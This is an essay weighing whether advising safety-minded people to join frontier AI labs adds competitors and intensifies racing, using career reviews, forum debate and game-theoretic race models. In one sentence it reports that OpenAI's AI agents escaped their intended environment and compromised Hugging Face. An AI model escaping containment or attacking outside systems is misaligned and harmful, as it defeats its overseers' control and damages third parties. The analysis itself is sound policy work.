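# Whether sending safety-minded people into AI labs creates more competitors in more places

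## The claim and where it comes from

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples in late 2026, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers compete with them. Some people who fear that these companies' systems could cause a catastrophe have gone to work there in the hope of making the outcome better. Career advisers who share the fear have often suggested doing so. Critics reply that following this advice may make things worse, because it strengthens several rival companies at once and gives people training they may later use to start more.

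The plainest version of the objection is a comment by Yonatan Cale on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, published a review of jobs at leading AI labs and posted a copy on the forum. Cale asked in reply what would happen to the race between the top labs if many members of the movement joined them. He wrote that he found it hard to make up his mind, but that if you want the entire field to move slowly, encouraging many people to enter a race on many competing teams seemed "maybe negative".

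He was referring to one of the review's reasons for thinking faster progress might be good, which was that speed could keep less cautious projects from entering the field. That is a reason to help a careful team get far ahead, but 80,000 Hours was sending its readers to many different organisations. Cale added that he sometimes tells people he hopes most of them won't reason this way.

Nobody in the thread answered Cale's question about the race. The review's author did reply to a comment about how to pick a lab, to one that compared lab jobs with jobs at an oil company, and to another of Cale's, about the common plan of joining as an engineer, building skills and pushing a little towards safe decisions. The author thought that plan was reasonable for many people and many roles, but was more sceptical about the pushing.

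### What the 2023 review advised

The review was more hesitant than its critics sometimes suggest. Its overall recommendation was "it's complicated", because a lab job might be the best option for some readers while others might do serious harm in one. Its best guess was that capabilities work, which makes AI systems able to do more rather than making them safer, is probably harmful on the whole because faster progress leaves society less time to prepare. It told readers to avoid some jobs, such as making the training of very large models more efficient, unless they felt "awesome" about the lab as a force for good.

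It set several considerations against that best guess. People are bad at predicting which research will help safety, so some capabilities work may be useful. Some of it makes models more useful without making them more dangerous. Delay might also backfire, because computing power would keep accumulating and progress could then come more suddenly. The last consideration, which Cale picked out, was about keeping less careful projects from entering.

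The advice rested on the hope that a leading lab which was also careful could do a great deal of good. *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, the version on 80,000 Hours' own site, lists several ways. Such a lab could use early, safe systems to help with safety research and security. It could study the most advanced models directly, test them for danger and warn others. It could also set an example for other projects, lobby governments credibly, and perhaps buy a rival to stop a dangerous release. The same page warns that a careless leader could generate hype and make incautious players more likely to enter the field. On this account, success at the frontier could either encourage or discourage new entrants, and the page does not say which effect is larger.

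80,000 Hours also declined to say which lab was the most careful. It thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to take the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse more seriously than others did, but the experts it had consulted disagreed about which of the three was best. It also named Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA as worth considering, because they had the resources to become rising stars in AI and needed more people who cared about safety, though it guessed that they were worse choices for most readers. This gave readers eight possible employers, and if you advise people to join a leading lab but can't tell them which, you will tend to spread them out, even unintentionally.

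An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that recruits spread across labs. Suppose three fairly careful labs would reach some dangerous level of capability in 60, 66 and 72 months, and a careless outsider would reach it in 84. If recruits join all three labs and cut each one's time by a tenth, the labs arrive after about 54, 59 and 65 months. The outsider is then 30 months behind the first lab instead of 24, which is the result hoped for in the review. But the lead, the gap between the foremost developer and the next one, has shrunk from 6 months to a little over 5, and the world has 6 months less to prepare. Suppose instead that all the recruits join the first lab and their effects add up, cutting its time by three tenths to 42 months. Its lead is then 24 months, which leaves far more room for care at the end, but everyone has 18 months less to prepare.

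So the review's argument and Cale's worry can both be right, because the argument concerns outsiders while the worry concerns the labs already in the race. Which should weigh more depends on how far you trust those labs to stay careful while they compete. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a 2026 forum post, describes the plan that fits the concentrated case, in which a safety-focused lab gets a real lead, then uses it to slow down and do safety work as AI begins to automate AI research. Recruits who strengthen all the leading labs equally don't help that plan and may hurt it.

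### The race

The pressure Cale had in mind is called race dynamics, in which rival developers move faster and take less care because others might get ahead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* ties it directly to the number of projects. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) When there are several projects, each has an incentive to develop capabilities before its competitors do, and this could be strong enough to make it neglect safety. In formal models of racing, whether an extra competitor adds to the pressure depends on conditions.

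People inside the race describe it in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved the problem of aligning and monitoring its systems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The pressure to race has limits, though, since the same article reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging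 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

"Safety-minded" describes people who base their career choices on the concern that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many of them have ties to effective altruism. Some do safety research at a lab, some work on policy or information security, and some write ordinary product code, so the term describes their motives more than their jobs. Journalists also apply it to companies. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* notes that Anthropic has pitched itself as the more safety-minded of the leading companies since its founders quit OpenAI in 2021, and that the two firms now compete intensely. This is a strong example for critics of the advice to join AI labs, although it doesn't show what the founders, or OpenAI, would have done otherwise.

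### The claim as a chain of steps

Cale's comment was a few lines long. The full claim that critics build on it has more parts, and each could be true or false independently of the others.

1. Advisers encourage safety-minded people to join frontier labs. Reviews are one channel and job boards another. In Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, the author complains that the 80,000 Hours job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety when some of them were plainly IT support or product management. The charity took down one of the listings he had flagged, and by his account little else changed.

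2. The recruits add to what each lab can do. How much they add depends on the counterfactual hire, the person who would have filled the job had the recruit declined it. If that person is nearly as good, the lab gains almost nothing. Ellen suspected that among top engineers the difference could be large.

3. Know-how moves when staff change employer. Much of what a lab knows about training large models is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and which travels mainly in people's heads. The 2023 review thought that skills and connections were probably the biggest effect of a lab job for someone early in a career, and it urged readers to be ready to switch. It had in mind a switch to work more exclusively focused on doing good, but a rival lab can use the same skills. Contracts restrain some of this movement. A non-compete clause, for example, bars a departing employee from joining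 or founding a rival for a set time.

4. Some of those who leave found labs of their own. A spin-off lab is a new AI developer whose founders came out of an existing one, with or without the old employer's blessing. Anthropic is the best-known case. The press has taken to calling the research-led companies that have appeared since about 2024 "neolabs", and veterans of older labs started most of them.

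5. Some of the new labs are in new places. A founder may prefer another city, or may be a returnee, a researcher who trained or worked abroad and goes back to the home country to work.

6. More competitors means less care. Without this step the rest of the chain describes only a growing industry.

People often treat two questions in this chain as one. The first is whether the movement of talent shapes competition among AI developers. The second is whether the movement of *safety-minded* talent does so in particular. If a researcher leaves a lab to get rich and builds a strong rival, that is evidence on the first question but almost no evidence about 80,000 Hours' advice. To blame the advice, a critic has to show that safety-minded recruits changed something that the people otherwise hired would not have changed. That might be true, because someone who joined a lab out of fear has a motive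 that an ordinary engineer lacks for founding a competitor, namely the belief that their employer is too careless. But the same fear might equally keep people from founding anything.

The claim is also narrower than the general case against working at a lab. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against such jobs, arguing that no lab has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. That argument would presumably apply even if there were only one lab. Ellen also worries that labs use their safety work to look responsible and so attract more idealistic engineers. The claim about competitors could be true or false whether or not these objections are sound.

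### Three versions of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is Cale's own, in which recruits spread out over labs that already exist. It assumes that people follow the advice and contribute something at the labs they join, but it doesn't require any new companies. It predicts stronger and perhaps more evenly matched competitors rather than more of them, so it depends on the idea that labs are less careful when the race is close. The number of labs recruits could join has grown since 2023. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, the charity's August 2024 update, counted four leading companies where the review had named three, and listed Mistral and xAI as contenders. It also expressed more concern about such jobs than the original had.

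A stronger version of the claim is that the safety community has brought new labs into being. Oliver Habryka argued this some months before Cale's comment, when he helped run Lightcone, an organisation with an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk and related causes. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reproduces the internal messages in which he and a colleague explained why they were closing the office. In the passages Ellen quotes, Habryka says that the community's ideas and people played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he would feel better about a world in which none of the three existed, though he was "quite uncertain" about it. He wrote that supporting Anthropic amounts to "adding another player to an AI arms race" unless one trusts its leaders. Someone who does trust them can accept all of his reasoning and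 still think the extra player is worth having.

This version is harder to prove than Cale's, because a critic has to show both that the founders would not have started a lab anyway and that nobody else would have taken the same place in the market with the same investors' money. If true, it has larger consequences, since a founder adds a whole team rather than one person. Ellen goes further and argues that OpenAI's push to build ever larger models led Google and others to copy it and compete. If he is right, a new lab could intensify the race even among firms that never lost an employee to it.

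The third, geographic version is that trained staff take their know-how to other cities and countries, and labs appear where there were none. It seems to have no published advocate. Cale wrote about organisations without discussing where they were, and Habryka's remarks concern how many labs exist. The geographic version extends their point naturally, because location affects who can slow a race down. One government can bind every lab on its territory, but a new lab abroad may be beyond the reach of any existing regulator. Binding labs under different governments requires those governments to agree, and the fear of China that Axios describes shows how hard the parties expect that to be.

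Plenty of people want labs in new places, and some of them cite safety as a reason. In *Frontier AI Initiative*, the European policy institute CFG endorses a publicly backed effort because it thinks Europe should do its own frontier research, with a focus on more reliable models. A July 2026 Semafor column takes the warnings of catastrophe seriously but concludes that they should not stop Europe from trying to develop its own safe AI industry. Both positions point to a difficulty for the geographic version of the claim, because a government that wants a domestic lab and is willing to pay for it may well get one whatever careers safety-minded people in California choose.

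## How the number of competitors affects caution

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether competition makes AI developers less careful. The argument that it does rests mostly on mathematical models, several of which were written to extend or respond to one short paper from 2013.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a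 safety level of 0.3 has a 70 percent chance of causing one.

Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 minus e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The higher the maximum capability, µ, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. Safety can only vary between 0 and 1, so if µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains little on a much more capable rival. If µ is 0.5, a mediocre team can beat an excellent one by being careless.

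Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick, an outcome game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The paper solves for this equilibrium in three situations that differ in what the teams know.

**No team knows any team's capability, including its own.** "Racing to the Precipice" described this as close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level times the enmity, e. Lowering safety also raises the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, but with n equal teams those are only one case in n. The gain and the added risk balance when safety equals µ/(en), or 1 if that comes to more than 1. Safety falls as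 the number of teams rises, because a team that will probably lose has little reason to make its victory safe. With µ and enmity both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 when there are two teams and 1/5 when there are five.

When each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is that capability divided by (en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. Weak teams take more risks because they have no other way to win, while strong teams can be careful and still have a chance. In this case, the most capable team always wins.

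**Everybody knows everybody's capability.** Of the competitors' capabilities, only the gap between the leader and the runner-up matters. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the runner-up has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below 0.2. The runner-up's AI would then have at most a 20 percent chance of working, so overtaking is worth at most 0.2 to it, counting its own success as 1. If it holds back, the leader's AI has a 40 percent chance of working, and the runner-up values that success half as much as its own, so holding back is also worth 0.2. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake, but it would if the leader chose a safety level above 0.4. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

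The number of teams matters in this last situation because it affects the lead. If the model draws n capabilities uniformly at random from 0 to 1, they divide that range into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the expected lead is 1/(n + 1). With enmity at 1, the winner's expected safety is 1/3 with two teams, 1/4 with three and 1/6 with five. The chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five, which matches the paper's general formula of 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) for cases where µ is no larger than enmity, e. Each extra team adds less risk than the one before, with a third team adding about 8 percentage points and a sixth about 2.

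The table shows the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas in two settings. In the first, recklessness matters a lot and the teams are bitter rivals. In the second, skill matters most and the rivalry is milder.

| What teams know | µ = 1, enmity 1, two teams | µ = 1, enmity 1, five teams | µ = 6, enmity 0.5, two teams | µ = 6, enmity 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
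| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but not always. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the risk is zero until there are enough teams for en to exceed µ. When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only a weak winner takes risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that all of them are weak. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8. But the risk at that point is only about 5 percent with either number of teams, so extra teams help only where the danger was already small.

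Enmity between teams matters about as much as the number of teams. If every team's capability is public and µ is 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 run a risk of about 67 percent, the same as two teams with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. They think encouraging mergers is the most useful way to address the number of teams.

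### What recruits do to the lead

The 2013 paper's formula for public capabilities can be extended to hiring, which the paper doesn't discuss. With three labs at capabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2. If safety-minded recruits add 0.1 to every lab's capability, the lead stays the same and so does the leader's safety. If they add 0.1 only to the leader, its safety rises to 0.3. If they add it only to the runner-up, the leader's safety falls to 0.1. Adding 0.1 only to the weakest lab doesn't change the leader's safety, because that lab still trails the runner-up.

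On this reading, sending recruits equally to all the leading labs is neutral, and Cale's worry is justified only if the labs that are behind gain more from them. That seems possible, since one extra good engineer may be more useful to a smaller team, but the leader may attract the best people.

The effect depends a lot on what "equal" means, though. If recruits multiply each lab's capability by 1.1 instead of adding a fixed amount, the two strongest labs go to 0.88 and 0.66, the lead grows to 0.22, and the leader can be slightly more careful. But the lead shrank in the earlier example, where recruits cut each lab's remaining time by a tenth. Capability in the model is an abstract score with no conversion into months.

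Recruits might also reduce enmity between labs. If people at rival labs share the same fears and trust each other, each lab may mind less when another wins. With a lead of 0.2, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.8 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.25, even if no lab's capabilities change. This is probably the best argument from the model for spreading safety-minded people widely, but it only works if they influence how their employers see one another.

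The larger gap in the model is that it leaves out time. Two races with identical leads are equally dangerous in it, even if one ends five years sooner, so it can't show the harm of every lab arriving earlier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Gan, presents a model that includes time. It covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Meanwhile, knowledge about safety accumulates and lowers the danger at every later stage.

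When three labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one rule set the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent. The labs move much faster without such a rule because each improves its odds of winning the commercial prize by speeding up, but bears only part of the danger it adds.

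In this setting, recruits who speed up every lab equally could do harm even if they don't change any lab's lead. A year of safety research at the baseline rate multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36, so losing a month raises that danger by about 9 percent. But a faster takeoff also exposes the world to each generation of dangerous systems for less time, and Gan shows that under some assumptions this effect is larger, so delay does more harm than good. Recruits who work on safety might also speed up safety research enough to make up for the lost months.

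Gan's result on the number of labs broadly agrees with the 2013 paper. If the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on how many labs there are, each lab races harder as more join, because it counts a smaller fraction of the danger as its own. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

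The exact figures deserve little weight. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, and he calls them a scenario, not an estimate. He also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, which means he assumed their speed rather than predicting it. When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest in the model makes labs choose that speed.

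### Why firms that fear a catastrophe join the race

Armstrong and his co-authors assume a fixed number of teams and don't ask why anyone would join the race. That question matters for the claim about new labs, because you might expect people who fear a catastrophe to stay out.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what they call doom. They find that a firm's expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, and that firms race even when it is negative.

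Dziuda explained why in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. She said a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Some invented numbers show how strong this reasoning can be. Suppose a firm values winning at 1, a rival's success at 0 and a catastrophe at −1, and its rivals will go ahead regardless, with a 60 percent chance of catastrophe. If the firm stays out, its expected value is −0.6. If it enters with an even chance of winning, it expects 0.2 from winning safely and −0.6 from catastrophe, for a total of −0.4. So it enters, even though it would much prefer that nobody built AGI, and even though its expected value would still be −0.2 if it were certain to beat its rivals. Entering remains the better choice unless the firm's own presence raises everyone's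 risk of catastrophe by more than about 13 percentage points, to above 73 percent.

A founder who cares only about money and believes catastrophe is possible would reason the same way, so the argument is hardly specific to safety-minded founders.

The paper also distinguishes fragmentation from an increase in each firm's resources, which critics of lab jobs tend to mix together. Fragmentation divides the same pool of resources among more firms. A spin-off lab that takes staff and investors from existing labs resembles this case. According to the paper, fragmentation raises both the industry's total speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives, because each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. New recruits joining existing labs are closer to the second case. When each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom changes direction at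 the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris's account, when there are few players, extra resources may make the outcome safer because firms can put more into safety as well as capability.

If recruits count as resources, then advising people to join existing labs could reduce the risk of doom when there are few labs and increase it when there are many. Founding new labs from the same pool of people looks bad in both cases. Nobody has estimated the critical number of labs at which the effect of joining reverses for real AI companies. It is therefore hard to say whether the industry was above or below that number when 80,000 Hours gave its advice in 2023, or whether the labs founded since then have changed the answer.

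### Whether a greater danger makes firms slow down

One could reply that competitors will slow down once the danger becomes serious enough. Economists disagree about this, mostly because they model the race differently.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect. The same risk appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the condition that determines when each one deploys its system, and even a player who fears the catastrophe more gains nothing by letting a rival cause it.

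Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They model two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing (holding back to let safety catch up) are both stable outcomes. When the risk is high, pacing is stable but racing is not.

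The firms in this model keep earning money from their existing AI while they pause, and a firm that stops cooperating can expect its rival to respond. Firms therefore lose less by holding back than they would in a race where everything depends on who deploys first. Cooperation is harder if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. This matters because labs do keep unreleased models largely to themselves.

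It also conflicts with one of the 2013 paper's better-known conclusions, that a race is safer the less teams know about each other's capabilities. In that model, teams choose their safety level once and never respond to what others do. They use information only to judge how much safety they must give up to win. In a race that unfolds over time, a firm can also use information to see that its rival has slowed down, and then slow down too.

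*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), finds limits on how far competition can push a dangerous technology. In its model, firms can stop developing the technology but can't start again, and only further development creates danger. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the technology always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it wrongly believed its rival was about to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for this upper limit extends to more than two firms. So in this model, extra firms don't lead to an endless race if competitors are rational and have good information.

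The outlook is worse when a firm suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever happens. If there is too little trust, every outcome of the model ends in disaster. That part of the paper covers only two firms, but more competitors would presumably make trust harder. If a firm is 90 percent sure that any given rival would stop, and judges each independently, it can be only about 66 percent sure that four rivals would all stop.

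### Entrants that start far behind

A new company usually starts behind the leaders, and in several of these models it has little effect while it stays there. Under the 2013 paper's rule for public capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on the runner-up. If a sixth team joins five others and gets its capability at random from the same range, it has a two-in-three chance of ranking outside the top two, where it has no effect. When capabilities are secret, even a weak newcomer affects the others, because they can't tell that it is weak.

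*Cooperating against Catastrophe* similarly treats only the most advanced firm's capability as dangerous, so a firm that is far behind can race without adding to the risk. But its speed can matter later. The leader may pause to let safety research catch up, but it plans to resume once its rival draws level, so a fast follower shortens the time available for that research.

An entrant who is far behind is the easiest to deter. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, compare the racers to runners near the end of a race. Someone far behind will probably give up. Two runners who are level may both avoid cheating, because each has a fair chance of winning honestly. The dangerous runner is somewhat behind and knows that cheating might still be enough to win.

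In their model, two states compete to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI-powered weapon. In each round, a state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state's technology isn't good enough to win with, the weaker state waits and the race is safer while the gap remains. If they are very hostile and the weaker state has a real chance of winning, it deploys early and recklessly. The leader may then take more risks too, to win before the other side causes a disaster. In that situation, the danger falls when the weaker state catches up.

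This contradicts the 2013 model, in which a smaller lead always means less safety. If Stafford and colleagues are right, helping a frustrated runner-up could sometimes make the race safer, and recruits who spread out across labs might do some good by making the labs more evenly matched. I would not rely too heavily on this, because they warn against reading their results as general advice to narrow gaps, and they think reducing hostility may work better.

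The pattern is more complicated with three racers. A race with one leader and two weaker rivals is safest when hostility is fairly low or the weaker technology is poor, while a three-way tie is safest when hostility is high and the weaker technology is good. Between these conditions, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. The three researchers suspect, but have not proved, that extra competitors would increase the risk among evenly matched states, because each would have a smaller chance of winning with technology that is both safe and effective.

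A leader might also offer a follower something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for coming first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper about the United States and China, has a more pessimistic result, in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

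The number of spin-off labs is therefore a poor measure of the damage they do. A new lab can have a large effect if it gets close to the leaders, but may have very little if it never nears the frontier.

### The assumptions behind the results

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so that a team with a small advantage is only somewhat more likely to win. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small advantages are decisive, because cutting a corner then does more to raise a team's chance of winning. They also find that, unless small advantages are very decisive, races are safer when capabilities are public than when they are private. This is because states that discover they are far apart compete less hard, which outweighs the extra recklessness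 of those that discover they are close.

So a critic who relies on these models is also assuming that a slight lead in the AI market brings an enormous reward. If several companies can prosper side by side, they face less pressure to skimp on safety, however many of them there are.

Another assumption of the 2013 model has the opposite effect. Only the winner can cause a disaster, which is why a distant entrant is harmless when capabilities are public. If a losing team's AI can also cause one, every additional lab adds to the danger, even a lab far behind the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's, because each side would prefer that the other take the precautions that protect them both.

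We can also learn little from the models about what a safety-minded lab would do differently, because the competitors in them generally share the same motives. In the 2013 paper, every team has the same enmity and the same dislike of disaster. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care about a catastrophe only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh remark in a footnote that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society. The main case these models allow for joining labs is that recruits could make the race safer by persuading their employer to count that harm. Recruits who only write better code just add to the lab's capability.

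### Whether any data test the models

None of these papers tests its predictions on AI companies. They use numbers chosen to illustrate a mechanism or, as in Gan's paper, taken from scenarios. The closest evidence comes from arms races between countries, and Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as mixed. Early studies found that wars were more common after rapid arms build-ups. Later ones found the link only for some kinds of arms race, and not for nuclear build-ups or races between bitter rivals. These studies also measure whether war breaks out rather than how carelessly a technology is developed.

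*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If leads are that small, the 2013 model predicts very little caution from the leading labs. But the figure measures the gap, not how labs responded to it. A proper test would look at whether labs shorten their safety testing or spend less on safety when a rival catches up. The effect of a new competitor would be hard to isolate, because there are so few frontier labs and so much else changes from year to year.

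The historical evidence consists of cases rather than tests, and these papers keep returning to the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations suggested that it wouldn't, but some of his colleagues stayed uneasy until the first test in 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to press on partly to the fear that Germany was building a bomb too. Germany was not close to succeeding, and was much further behind than the people working on the American project believed. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known this.

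## What a safety-minded recruit adds to an existing lab

A safety-minded engineer deciding whether to join a frontier lab can't be sure that joining would change anything, because somebody else might do the work anyway. The same uncertainty applies to Einstein's regret over his 1939 letter to Roosevelt about atomic bombs, which makes sense only if the letter made a difference.

One way to judge how a safety-minded recruit affects a lab's speed is to compare the recruit's contribution with that of the person the lab would otherwise have hired, then add any effect the recruit has on who else joins.

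### The test with numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab makes 500 units of progress a year, where one unit is what an average engineer contributes, and at that pace it will reach some dangerous level of capability in five years. A junior engineer joins and contributes 0.8 units a year. The next candidate would have contributed 0.75. The lab gains 0.05 units a year over hiring that candidate, or 0.01 percent, and reaches the dangerous level about four hours sooner.

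Now suppose a senior researcher joins who contributes 20 units a year, mostly by choosing what a team works on, and the next-best candidate would have contributed 12. Two strong people also join to work with the researcher, and each contributes 5 units a year, compared with 3 from the person the lab would otherwise have hired. The lab gains 8 units from the researcher and 4 from the two followers, or 2.4 percent in all, and arrives about six weeks sooner. The senior researcher's output is 25 times the junior engineer's, but the effect on the lab's progress is 240 times as large.

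The estimate that the junior engineer makes the lab arrive four hours sooner assumes that the next candidate is nearly as good. If the lab hires everyone who is good enough and still has unfilled posts, the engineer's post would otherwise have stayed empty. The full 0.8 units then count, and the lab arrives about three days sooner. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on whether labs are short of posts or of good enough candidates.

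80,000 Hours thinks the labs are short of people. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* cites their high salaries and fast hiring as signs that talent holds them back, and adds that a job offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next person. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, made a similar point about safety jobs in a January 2026 podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Hiring managers tell him that they have the money and the need but can't find people who meet their standard. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and most of what they described was consistent with this. But some larger organisations had room to grow and couldn't because of internal limits on headcount, so a recruit there takes a job that would otherwise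 go to someone else.

When a safety-minded recruit takes a job at one frontier lab, the good engineer who would otherwise have been hired may well go to another. That lab then turns away someone slightly worse, and so on until somebody leaves the field. The industry as a whole gains the recruit's output minus that last person's, which could be much more than the first lab gains. A recruit may therefore also strengthen rival labs a little, even without ever changing jobs.

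People who use replaceability to defend lab jobs often apply it only to the harm. If another engineer would have written the same code, another safety researcher might have run the same experiments, so the benefit shrinks too. The remaining benefit comes mostly from the difference between what the recruit cares about and what the replacement would care about. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* relied on this difference, arguing that whoever takes the job instead will on average be less skilled and less motivated by safety, which leaves the lab with staff who worry less. He thought this probably justified taking even capabilities jobs.

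There is less evidence on the second part of the test, who else joins. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for a similar safety job at Anthropic, Fortune (2024) suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety was becoming more important in the competition for AI talent. If so, a well-known safety researcher could attract people who would otherwise have avoided the lab, some of whom will do capabilities work, but nobody seems to have counted these recruits.

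### The disagreement among the experts

Before publishing its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a role that also advances capabilities. It chose people it knew to disagree. Eleven answered, all anonymously, and 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* prints their replies in full.

Expert 8 estimated that adding one person to the field would bring dangerous AI forward by about 15 hours, assuming that the field needed ten years to build it and that everyone contributed equally. Expert 8 based the size of the field on the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. Expert 8 thought that having worried people spread through the field, where they could shape its norms and perhaps lead new areas of safety research, was worth much more than those 15 hours.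 Expert 10 agreed that a single engineer or researcher usually makes little difference, and thought it wasn't hard to outweigh the harm by helping an organisation do better safety research or by gaining skills and connections.

Expert 9 disagreed, arguing that the field is small and that a few top researchers and engineers are single-handedly responsible for a large share of its progress. On this view, a very talented person who chooses safety over capabilities does twice as much good, because capabilities advance more slowly without them and they use the extra time to work on safety.

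Expert 8 and Expert 9 can both be roughly right, Expert 8 about most recruits and Expert 9 about a few. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 authors produce half of all progress. Then one more person as productive as those 60 brings dangerous AI forward by about a month, while one more ordinary author brings it forward by about seven hours. This is a problem for advisers because nobody can reliably tell the two kinds of recruit apart at the start of a career, and advisers most want to reach the talented ones.

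Several of the others judged junior and senior roles differently. Expert 1 thought that what a junior technical recruit learns probably does more good than the work does harm, but warned against some senior roles, such as raising money for a lab or hyping its results. Expert 4 also accepted joining to learn, as long as people kept friends who worry about AI, but thought people should lobby from inside only from a very senior role. Expert 6 cared more about the type of work and was most wary of work that makes training large models more efficient, but told students not to worry, because the vast majority of their projects don't matter much.

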